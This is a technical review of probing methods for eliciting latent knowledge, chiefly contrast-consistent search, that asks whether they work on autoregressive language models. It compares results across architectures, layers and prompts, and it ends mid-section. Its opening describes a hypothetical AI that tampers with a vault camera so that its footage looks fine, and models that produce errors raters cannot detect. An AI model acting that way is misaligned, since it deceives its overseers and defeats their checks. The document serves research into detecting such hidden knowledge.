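# Eliciting latent knowledge from autoregressive language models: do probe methods developed on other architectures work on them?

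## Latent knowledge, probes and the three kinds of transformer

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained model to report information that it holds internally but that its output omits or contradicts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, set out the problem in general form. One group of methods for language models bypasses the output and fits a small classifier, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes while producing it. Contrast-consistent search is the best-known of these methods that needs no labels. Its first test, in 2022, included one autoregressive model, and the method did poorly on it.

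An autoregressive model predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most large language models now work this way. The main exception is the diffusion language model, which refines many pieces in parallel and already handles some commercial workloads. A probing method that fails on autoregressive models is therefore of little use on most of the systems people use.

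### When a model holds more than it reports

Christiano and colleagues explained the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system guards a diamond. The system contains a predictor that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted footage people would like. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict the footage correctly after tampering, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, and the people judging the footage have no access to that information.

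An obvious remedy is to train an extra output, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using simple cases where people are sure of the answer. But two different reporters fit such data equally well. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would say after watching the footage. The two differ only in cases that fool people, so training on cases that people judge correctly does not favor the translator. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator fits them better.

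Language models have a version of the same problem. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They traced both failures to the training objective and so doubted that larger models alone would fix them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, similarly notes that simply asking a model may not produce a truthful answer. People often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always the most truthful.

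The two research programs have different standards of success. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that holds up in the worst case they can construct. Burns and colleagues test their method on existing models, mostly with yes-no questions. Their method requires that the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing the text, because otherwise its internal state contains no such judgment for a probe to find.

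### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

Before a language model processes the text "Are cats mammals? Yes", software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text might become five tokens: "Are", "cats", "mammals", "?" and "Yes". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each vector, partly by mixing in information from other positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers, so its layers produce 160 activations for this text, each several thousand numbers long.

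A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in an activation by a weight, summing the results and adding a constant. The score is *w·h + b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is the probe's weights and *b* is its constant. A squashing function then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a model's activations have only two numbers, and that "Yes" gives (2.0, 0.5) while replacing it with "No" gives (0.4, 1.5). A probe with weights *w* = (1, −1) and constant *b* = 0 scores these invented activations 1.5 and −1.1, which become probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.25, so it classes "Yes" as the true answer. Fitting a probe means choosing *w* and *b*, with or without labels, and leaves the model unchanged.

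The term "probe" for such classifiers comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compares them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In the image classifiers they studied, probes improved with depth, even though no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. In ResNet-50, the probe's error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 at the last block they read. A linear probe thus measures how easily a simple rule can extract information, so failure at one layer is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

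In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing, Belinkov (2021) stressed that researchers train the probe separately from the model. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not that the model uses the property to produce its output.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three autoregressive models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They found the direction in activation space that best separated true answers from false ones, then added it to the activations to push the models toward true answers. When matched for side effects on unrelated text, this direction worked only 21 to 64 percent as well as a cruder one, the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

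### What each position can see

The mixing step inside a layer, called attention, computes a weighted average for each position over the vectors at other positions. A mask sets some of those weights to zero. The three kinds of transformer differ mainly in this mask, as Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model.

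In an encoder-only model such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, each position can draw on every position in the input, so the activation at "cats" can depend on "Yes", three tokens later. In an autoregressive model such as GPT-J, a causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at "cats" can depend only on "Are" and "cats".

An encoder-decoder model such as T5 has an encoder, in which each position can attend to the whole input, and a decoder, which generates the output under a causal mask. Each decoder position can also attend to the encoder's entire output. The experimenter therefore has to choose which of the two receives the answer. To probe the encoder, Burns and colleagues gave it the question and answer together and left the decoder's input empty. To probe the decoder, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder.

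The difference shows up when two copies of the question carry different answers, "Yes" and "No":

| Model and layout | What the activation at "cats" can depend on | Where the two copies can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | all five tokens | every position |
| Encoder-decoder, whole text in the encoder | all five tokens | every encoder position |
| Encoder-decoder, answer in the decoder | the four question tokens | the answer, in the decoder |
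| Autoregressive | "Are" and "cats" | the answer and anything after it |

The last row follows from the mask, whatever the model has learned. Before the first layer, the vector at "cats" depends only on that token and its place in the text. The first layer mixes in "Are". Each later layer mixes the vectors at "Are" and "cats" again, and neither contains anything from further right. So the activations at "Are", "cats", "mammals" and "?" are identical in the two copies, and subtracting one copy from the other gives zero at those tokens. A probe that compares the copies can find a difference only from the answer onward.

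The activation at "?" may still contain the model's forecast of the answer. Sadeghi and Becker used such activations, taken at the last token of a question before any answer existed, to predict whether the model could answer correctly. But a forecast of the next token differs from a judgment about an answer already in the text, and the forecast may have all the faults of the output that the probe was meant to bypass.

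If a template places the answer in the middle, an autoregressive model can reflect it at every token from there on. The causal mask only prevents the model from reflecting the answer at earlier tokens. Burns and colleagues always read the last token, which comes no earlier than the answer in all three architectures, so the mask cannot by itself explain a poor result there.

It may contribute indirectly, because an autoregressive model computes its activations for the question without access to the answer, and those for the early words of the question without access to the later ones. Raffel and colleagues measured the effect on performance by training pairs of models with the same size and objective, changing only the mask over the input. The version with full visibility over the input averaged 81.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 74.7 for the version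 with a causal mask throughout. The models had roughly 110 million parameters and were fine-tuned for each task, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

In the first test of contrast-consistent search, the label "encoder-decoder" covers results from two attention layouts. For T5 and its relative UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues reported results from the encoder, where every position has access to the whole text, but for T0, another relative, they used the decoder. GPT-J was the only one of their six models in which a causal mask covered the question as well as the answer.

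### Accuracy, ceilings and AUROC

Zero-shot accuracy is how often a model's own output is correct when the prompt contains no examples. Burns and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of two candidates it rated more probable. On ten datasets with balanced answers, where guessing yields 50 percent, GPT-J scored 53.2 percent.

Encoder-only models do not generate text, so the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa to recognize whether one sentence follows from another, and then used the resulting scores as answers. They also probed these fine-tuned versions, so a comparison between GPT-J and DeBERTa involves a difference in training as well as architecture.

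The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of a probe fitted with correct labels to the same activations. For GPT-J it was 78.1 percent, 25 points above the accuracy of the model's output. An unsupervised method might recover some of this gap. Calling the whole gap latent knowledge would be too generous, because the labeled probe learns the task from up to 600 examples per dataset, whereas the model has to infer it from the prompt alone. The ceiling is also not a strict limit, because a probe fitted to a few hundred examples can miss the best direction.

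Many later studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But the same probe classifies only three of the five statements correctly with a cutoff at 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so an AUROC of 0.83 doesn't imply an accuracy of 83 percent. A probe that scores every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

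### What "does it transfer?" can mean

People who ask whether a probing method transfers to autoregressive models may have either of two questions in mind.

One question is whether the same method works on a new model when the experimenter fits a new probe. The experimenter keeps the paired statements, the training objective, the prompts, and the choice of token and layer, and fits the probe to the new model's activations. Burns and colleagues did this with GPT-J.

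The other question is whether the method works after changes, such as using a different token, layer or wording. A method can fail as published and succeed once adapted. Comparing it with a supervised probe helps explain a failure. If the supervised probe does well where the unsupervised one fails, the information is present and the unsupervised method didn't find it. If both fail, the experimenter may be reading the wrong token or layer, or the model may not represent the answer linearly. Adaptation can also introduce labels into an unsupervised method, because picking the layer with the best accuracy requires them even if training the probe does not.

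Neither question is about taking a finished probe from one model and applying it to another. That generally fails because a probe's weights refer to particular coordinates, and each model has its own. If the two models' activations differ in length, the probe cannot be multiplied with the second model's activations. Even if the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other. Scales differ too. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-using models, points out that even a smaller and a larger model from the same family need a learned conversion.

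A probe for one model can be converted into a probe for another. Sadeghi and Becker ran the same 12,800 neutral texts through two models and fitted a linear map that predicts model A's activations from model B's: *h*<sub>A</sub> ≈ *M h*<sub>B</sub> + *c*. Substituting this into the probe's score *w·h*<sub>A</sub> gives a new probe for model B with weights *M*<sup>T</sup>*w*, plus a constant. The converted probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of model B's own probe. If model B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the converted probe has one between about 0.88 and 0.93.

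Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had earlier used linear maps to transfer probes between two small Pythia models. Those models and the three that Sadeghi and Becker used are all autoregressive, so these results don't show whether a probe fitted on an encoder such as DeBERTa would still work after being transferred to an autoregressive model.

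## How contrast-consistent search works, and its first scores on each architecture

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a new linear probe to a language model's activations on a set of unlabeled yes-no questions. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question, so if a probe outputs the probability that a statement is true, its outputs for the two answers should add up to one. Burns and colleagues searched for a probe whose outputs add up to one, expecting that few features other than truth would meet this condition.

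### Contrast pairs

Contrast-consistent search turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. In one template, the question is whether the sentiment of a review such as "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, and the two texts end in "positive" and "negative". Any two mutually exclusive answers work. AG News, a collection of news articles, has four topics, so the researchers drew one wrong topic at random for each article and listed it and the right one in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. The two texts then end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

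The model processes the copies separately, and the experimenter saves one activation from each. The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one text is true and the other false. CCS should detect the difference in truth and ignore the difference in wording. Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" copies with their own average.

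Without this step, a probe could learn which word came last instead of whether the statement is true. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation starts at 3 for a "Yes" copy and −3 for a "No" copy, and that the model adds 1 if the statement is true and subtracts 1 if it is false. The "Yes" copies then have values of 4 or 2, and the "No" copies −2 or −4. A probe on this coordinate could call every "Yes" copy true and every "No" copy false, and its outputs would still be confident and add up to one. If half the statements in each set are true, the "Yes" copies average 3 and the "No" copies −3. Subtracting each set's average gives true statements the value 1 and false ones −1 in both sets.

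The subtraction removes only what all copies in a set have in common, so an effect of the word "Yes" that varies from question to question remains.

Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, a step they considered less essential. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list of faults in the first public code, scaling matters a lot when training includes even a slight penalty on large weights.

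### The probe and its two losses

The probe is the linear one described earlier: a score *w·h + b*, which a sigmoid function squashes into a probability. Here *h* is the activation after the subtraction. Call the outputs for the two copies *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the sum of two losses small, averaged over all pairs:

- consistency loss = (*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))²
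- confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no))²

For a pair with *p*(yes) = 0.9 and *p*(no) = 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. CCS answers the question by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so it answers "Yes".

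| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. One that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss. Neither probe minimizes the sum of the two losses. If a probe outputs the same *p* for every input, the sum is (2*p* − 1)² + *p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.4, where it equals 0.20. A probe with a loss above 0.20 therefore does worse, by the method's own measure, than one that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4.

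Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, using no labels in either step.

The averaged answer exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p*(yes) is larger than *p*(no), which happens exactly when *w*·(*h*<sub>yes</sub> − *h*<sub>no</sub>) is positive. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the constant *b* cancels, along with everything the two activations have in common. For example, the answer is "yes" whether *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are 0.52 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.2.

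Fry and colleagues advised against reading the probe outputs as probabilities. They probed the encoder and decoder of a mid-sized UnifiedQA model on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. The encoder outputs were far more confident than the decoder outputs, but their accuracy was only 52 percent, compared with 98 percent for the decoder.

On Llama-2-7B, an autoregressive model, CCS probes scored much higher when trained with only the confidence loss than with only the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared both versions with full CCS and averaged the results over 30 random starts. On Amazon product reviews, full CCS reached 93 percent, the confidence loss alone 94 percent, and the consistency loss alone 67 percent. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 87, 81 and 60 percent.

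The confidence loss appears to do more than prevent a constant output of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried two other ways of preventing it, fixing the length of *w* and removing the directions in which the training data did not vary, but neither made up for the missing loss. Their explanation is that outputs near 0 or 1 require large scores, and when the length of *w* is fixed, only directions along which the activations vary a lot can produce them. The confidence loss thus steers the probe toward prominent features of the data, and truth is often one of them because the experimenter built the pairs to differ in it.

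### Choosing the sign

The first two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers. A low loss shows that a probe separates the pairs into two groups, but it doesn't show which group holds the questions whose answer is "Yes" (the sign ambiguity).

The loss can even be lower for the wrong probe. Reversing the sign of *w* and *b* turns every output *p* into 1 − *p*, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The total loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02, while the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". This happens because the confidence loss is slightly asymmetric and is lower when the two outputs add up to less than one. Schouten and Bloem used a symmetric version from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). It gives a probe and its reverse the same loss, so it still doesn't determine which of the two is right.

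Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the probe's sign. They scored each set of test predictions with both signs and kept the higher accuracy, which Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it prevents CCS accuracy from falling below 50 percent. A probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions would average about 52 percent under this rule.

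Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to identify the group of true statements without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups, so one must be true and the other false. Then "both are true" is false, and "at least one is true" is true. We can therefore label the groups by seeing where the probe puts either combined statement. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this kind of logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

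*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a later software package, instead resolves the sign ambiguity with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another. Platt scaling usually fits these two numbers to labeled examples, in which case the method requires some supervision.

### Contrastive representation clustering

Since the answer depends only on the difference *h*<sub>yes</sub> − *h*<sub>no</sub>, contrastive representation clustering (CRC) works with the differences directly. If truth has its own direction in activation space, the difference points one way along it when the right answer is "Yes" and the opposite way when it is "No", so the differences form two groups on either side of zero.

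The main form of CRC finds the top principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It projects every difference onto that direction and splits the projections at zero. This takes a single calculation, with no random start or training loop, but the sign is as ambiguous as before.

A direction with a large spread is not necessarily important, because a network can stretch a direction in one layer and undo the stretch in the next. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a second form, bimodal salience search, which looks for two tight groups instead of a wide spread. It splits the projected differences at zero, adds up the variance within each group, and divides the sum by the total variance. A small ratio means most of the variation lies between the groups. Both forms scored within about a point of CCS on average.

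CRC fails when the members of a pair differ in something more prominent than truth. Schouten and Bloem found such a case in Llama-2-7B when they used the activations at the period after the answer in the Amazon reviews. The top component classified 53 percent of the reviews correctly, and the next one classified 92 percent correctly. CCS reached 93 percent on the same activations.

### The first test

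Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets:

- sentiment: IMDB and Amazon reviews
- topic: AG News and DBpedia
- inference, meaning whether one text supports or answers another: RTE and QNLI
- choosing the more plausible cause, effect or story ending: COPA and Story Cloze
- yes-no questions about a passage: BoolQ
- everyday physical reasoning: PIQA

The experiments used 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 for COPA, with balanced answers and about nine prompt templates. Probes were fitted on 60 percent of the examples and tested on the rest. Every probe read the last token in the last layer.

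For T5, UnifiedQA and T0, "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tried both the encoder and the decoder and kept whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss, which can be computed without labels.

The table also includes a corrected zero-shot accuracy. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so the researchers shifted the cutoff until half of a model's answers fell on each side. This correction relies on the datasets being balanced. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of the distance from 50 percent to the supervised ceiling that CCS covers. For GPT-J, it is 11.7 points out of 28.1.

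| Model | Type and part read | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Share of gap closed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder-only | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 41% |
| DeBERTa | encoder-only | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 79% |
| GPT-J | autoregressive | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 42% |
| T5 | encoder-decoder, encoder | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 62% |
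| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder, encoder | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 81% |
| T0 | encoder-decoder, decoder | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 68% |

T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for calibrated zero-shot.

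GPT-J has the lowest CCS accuracy of the six models, but CCS still beat GPT-J's own calibrated output by 5.7 points. The researchers estimate that the standard error of such an average is at most about 0.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.4-point difference between GPT-J and RoBERTa is well within that error.

### Untrained probes and repeated searches

A probe that has learned nothing can score much higher than 50 percent, the baseline used in the last column. Roger (2023) showed this with UnifiedQA and GPT-J in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90 percent, and tested CCS probes with random weights and no training. On some easy datasets, these untrained probes averaged about 75 percent.

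Choosing the sign explains part of this, since a random direction that gets most answers wrong is flipped and counted as getting most of them right. But that alone would give a score near 52 percent. The rest must come from the activations, which differ between true and false answers along so many directions that a random one often partly reflects that difference.

Burns replied in the comments under Roger's post that the result was not too surprising for UnifiedQA and the easiest datasets, because training on question answering should make a truth-like direction especially prominent. Burns doubted that the result would hold for most models and datasets, and also considered the gain from 75 to 95 percent accuracy large because it cuts the errors to a fifth. But Burns agreed that later work should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50 percent accuracy.

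Fry and colleagues made that comparison on five datasets, using GPT-Neo, an older model related to GPT-J, as their autoregressive model. The random column shows the average score of ten untrained probes.

| Dataset | GPT-Neo: CCS | GPT-Neo: random | GPT-Neo: supervised | DeBERTa: CCS | DeBERTa: random | DeBERTa: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 62.3 | 55.3 | 82.3 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 95.5 |
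| Amazon | 59.5 | 64.2 | 88.0 | 94.8 | 81.5 | 95.0 |
| BoolQ | 50.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 82.8 |
| AG News | 52.5 | 54.8 | 95.0 | 50.0 | 65.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | 50.5 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 89.3 |
| Average | 55.1 | 56.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 91.4 |

As Burns said, random probes do much worse on some models than on others. They averaged 73 percent on DeBERTa and 56 percent on GPT-Neo. But CCS did no better than random probes on GPT-Neo, and it beat them by less than five points on DeBERTa. Its largest gain was on the decoder of UnifiedQA, where CCS averaged 83 percent and random probes averaged 63 percent. On DeBERTa's AG News activations, the trained probe did worse than an untrained one.

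Given these figures, part of DeBERTa's 79 percent in the last column of the first table probably comes from activations in which almost any direction does well. Burns and colleagues did not measure random probes, so nobody can recompute the column for their six models from the published accuracies.

Roger's other main check was whether CCS finds one special direction. Roger ran CCS for 20 rounds, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When Roger trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where it went from 92 percent in the first round to 91 in the second. Roger concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction that represents the model's beliefs, and that picking out the right one, or the right combination, would take at least 20 bits of additional information.

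Burns answered that the original work had never claimed there was a uniquely good direction, and that what mattered was whether the 20 probes disagree about any answers. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them, and all sort the statements the same way. In an example from the discussion, every true statement is at (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate is then a perfect classifier at right angles to all the others, even though there is only one distinction to find.

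Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 percent. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature. It is weak evidence, because another commenter built artificial data with two separate predictive coordinates and found that the same operation made linear classifiers fail there too. Testing Burns's objection would require comparing the 20 probes answer by answer, which neither side did.

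Roger also looked at the CCS loss on test questions and found that it was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes had overfitted and often rated both answers to a new question true, or both false. They still picked the right answer in most cases, because the choice depends only on which answer gets the higher output. Burns replied that CCS is a way of sorting examples into two clusters, and that accuracy matters more than the loss. But a probe that rates both "Yes" and "No" true breaks the consistency rule that was supposed to identify truth.

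### How far architecture explains the pattern

Burns wrote that CCS seemed to work less consistently on autoregressive models, for reasons the researchers did not understand well. The first table supports this only loosely, because it contains just one autoregressive model, GPT-J. It also contains a strong counterexample in RoBERTa, an encoder-only model on which CCS did about as badly as on GPT-J. DeBERTa has the same kind of attention mask as RoBERTa, yet CCS closed 79 percent of the gap on DeBERTa and 41 percent on RoBERTa, a difference nearly as wide as the range over all six models.

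Model size explains some of this at best. DeBERTa, whose largest standard version has about 1.5 billion parameters, did better than RoBERTa, whose largest has about 355 million. But GPT-J came last despite having 6 billion parameters.

Training on question answering has a clearer effect. UnifiedQA is T5 with additional question-answering training, and both results come from the encoder. CCS accuracy was 71.5 percent for T5 and 82.1 percent for UnifiedQA, and the share of the gap closed rose from 62 to 81 percent. One of the ten datasets, BoolQ, was in UnifiedQA's training data, but one dataset can account for only part of an average difference of 10.6 points. GPT-J was trained only to predict the next token, with no additional training on question answering.

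Burns and colleagues used versions of the two encoder-only models that had been fine-tuned on MNLI, which is the same kind of task as RTE. If Fry and colleagues used the same version of DeBERTa, its 81 percent on RTE is weak evidence about encoders in general. The fine-tuning seems unnecessary on an easy task. On Amazon reviews, Burns and colleagues found that CCS reached 93.7 percent with a DeBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI and about 94 percent with the one that had. They did not report this comparison for the harder datasets.

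A low CCS score can also reflect a model's inability to do the task. For GPT-Neo on BoolQ and RTE, even the supervised probe stayed below 60 percent, so an unsupervised one had almost nothing to find. An average over datasets mixes such cases with real failures of the method. On Amazon reviews, the supervised probe reached 88 percent and CCS 60, so CCS missed information that was present in the model.

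RoBERTa's low average probably reflects a similar split between easy and hard tasks. *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project by Byun and Baker, ran a modified version of the original code on RoBERTa-large with the same MNLI fine-tuning. CCS reached 87.5 percent on IMDB and 88.9 percent on Amazon. If the probes of Burns and colleagues did equally well on these two datasets, their average of 62.1 percent over all ten means they averaged about 56 percent on the other eight.

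The same split appears in a more recent autoregressive model. Schouten and Bloem read Llama-2-7B at layer 16, halfway up the network, with these results for the token that contains the answer:

| Dataset | Mean CCS accuracy over 30 random starts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about which country a city is in | 99 | 0 |
| Amazon | 93 | 0 |
| IMDB | 87 | 0 |
| SNLI (inference) | 71 | 14 |
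| COPA | 59 | 6 |
| RTE | 54 | 6 |

The Amazon figure is within two points of DeBERTa's. A causal mask therefore doesn't prevent CCS from working, at least on sentiment and simple facts. The model, the layer and the prompts all differ from those in the GPT-J test, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the difference.

A failure can also come from the contrast pairs, when their members differ in some way more prominent than which answer is right. Each COPA question offers two possible causes or effects of an event, and often one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. Schouten and Bloem solved directly for the directions along which the members of a pair are most nearly opposite, without the random starts of CCS. On COPA, the leading direction tracked whether the option was good or bad news, and it predicted the right answer no better than chance. The second direction predicted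 it with 70 percent accuracy, so the model had represented the answer. AG News may be a similar case. CCS stayed below 60 percent on it for all three models that Fry and colleagues tested, including the encoders, while supervised probes reached 94 percent or more.

The comparison between GPT-J and T5 most favors an architectural explanation. After calibration, the models' own answers were almost equally poor, at 56.0 percent accuracy for GPT-J and 58.8 percent for T5, but CCS reached 61.7 percent on GPT-J and 71.5 percent on T5. T5's encoder computes every activation from the whole text, which may explain the gap. However, T5's developers, unlike GPT-J's, also mixed labeled tasks into the pre-training of the models they released.

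Results from the two halves of UnifiedQA are further evidence that the causal mask alone doesn't explain the difference in scores between architectures. Fry and colleagues used a smaller version than the 11-billion-parameter one that Roger tested, and their CCS probes averaged 69 percent on the encoder and 83 percent on the decoder. The decoder has the causal mask, although it can also use the encoder's unmasked representation of the question. Without BoolQ, which UnifiedQA had trained on, the recalculated averages are 73 and 79 percent. The choice of where to probe a single model can therefore affect scores about as much as the choice between T5 and GPT-J.

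That choice may have gone wrong for GPT-J in particular. According to the list of faults in the first public code, the program added a space and an end-of-text token after the answer in GPT-J's prompts, where it should have added nothing. The last token would then have been the end-of-text token instead of the answer. The list does not show whether the published 61.7 percent came from prompts with this fault. If it did, the fault could have affected the score, because Roger found that some kinds of text added after the answer lowered CCS accuracy on GPT-J's last layer but not on UnifiedQA's encoder.

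## Which token and which layer to read in an autoregressive model

In an autoregressive model, the last layer's activation at the last token is used only to predict the next token. A final matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training therefore doesn't favor keeping a judgment about the previous statement in the last layer unless it improves that prediction. After "Are cats mammals? Yes", for example, the most likely next token may be a line break whether or not the answer is right. An activation in the middle of the network has more uses, because later layers build on it and attention carries it to later tokens.

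T5's encoder is different because its last layer feeds a decoder that may use any part of the text. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared training objectives and found the same contrast. Models trained to predict the next token lost information about earlier text toward the top layers, as the prediction formed. Translation models kept most of the information about each word. Models trained to fill in masked words first lost some information about a token's identity, then recovered it in the top layers.

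The last layer is therefore specialized in masked encoders too. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of several models on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. A middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, both in the encoder-only model BERT and in the autoregressive models Pythia and Llama 3. Activations changed more sharply from layer to layer in the autoregressive models than in BERT. None of the tasks involved judging whether a statement was true.

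### Adding text after the answer

Every prompt in the first test of CCS ended with the answer. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger checked whether the method still worked when more text followed the answer. Roger argued that a feature that represents truth should be detectable at other positions in the text, and that if it isn't, the method is unlikely to work on ordinary writing.

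Roger tried three endings: a period, the confirmation "That's right!", and the request "Mark for this question:". The experiment compared UnifiedQA's encoder with GPT-J, the last layer with the one eight layers earlier, and CCS with logistic regression, the labeled probe behind the supervised ceiling. Roger again used only datasets on which the labeled probe did well. The results for CCS were:

| Model and layer | Answer last, or followed by a period | Followed by "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" |
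|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder, last layer | the encoder's best results | no change |
| UnifiedQA encoder, eight layers earlier | below the last layer | no change |
| GPT-J, last layer | about the same as eight layers earlier | sometimes much worse |
| GPT-J, eight layers earlier | about the same as the last layer | better than the last layer |

Roger offered an explanation and labeled it speculative. UnifiedQA's encoder builds abstractions layer by layer for the decoder to use, so its last layer should contain the most information about truth. GPT-J also builds abstractions, but it then uses them to predict the next token and may discard the unhelpful ones in its last layers. When the answer comes last in the text, the next token is often related to whether the answer was right. A distracting ending removes this relation, and the information about truth then survives only in earlier layers.

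Logistic regression on GPT-J's last layer did as well with the distracting endings as without them. This doesn't fit the idea that the model had discarded the information, because training on labels could not have recovered it. Roger wrote that the reason was still unclear.

The information may still be in the last layer but be less prominent there. A probe trained on labels can use a small difference, while CCS tends to find large ones. Truth was less prominent in Llama-2-7B at the period after the answer, where Schouten and Bloem found it in the second principal component instead of the first. Roger did not check the principal components in GPT-J.

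The request for a mark also fits poorly with Roger's explanation. Predicting the mark well depends on whether the answer was right, so this ending should have kept the statement's truth relevant to the next token. GPT-J may be bad at marking, or it may be predicting the number of marks available, as printed on an exam paper.

### Layers in the first test and in Chinchilla

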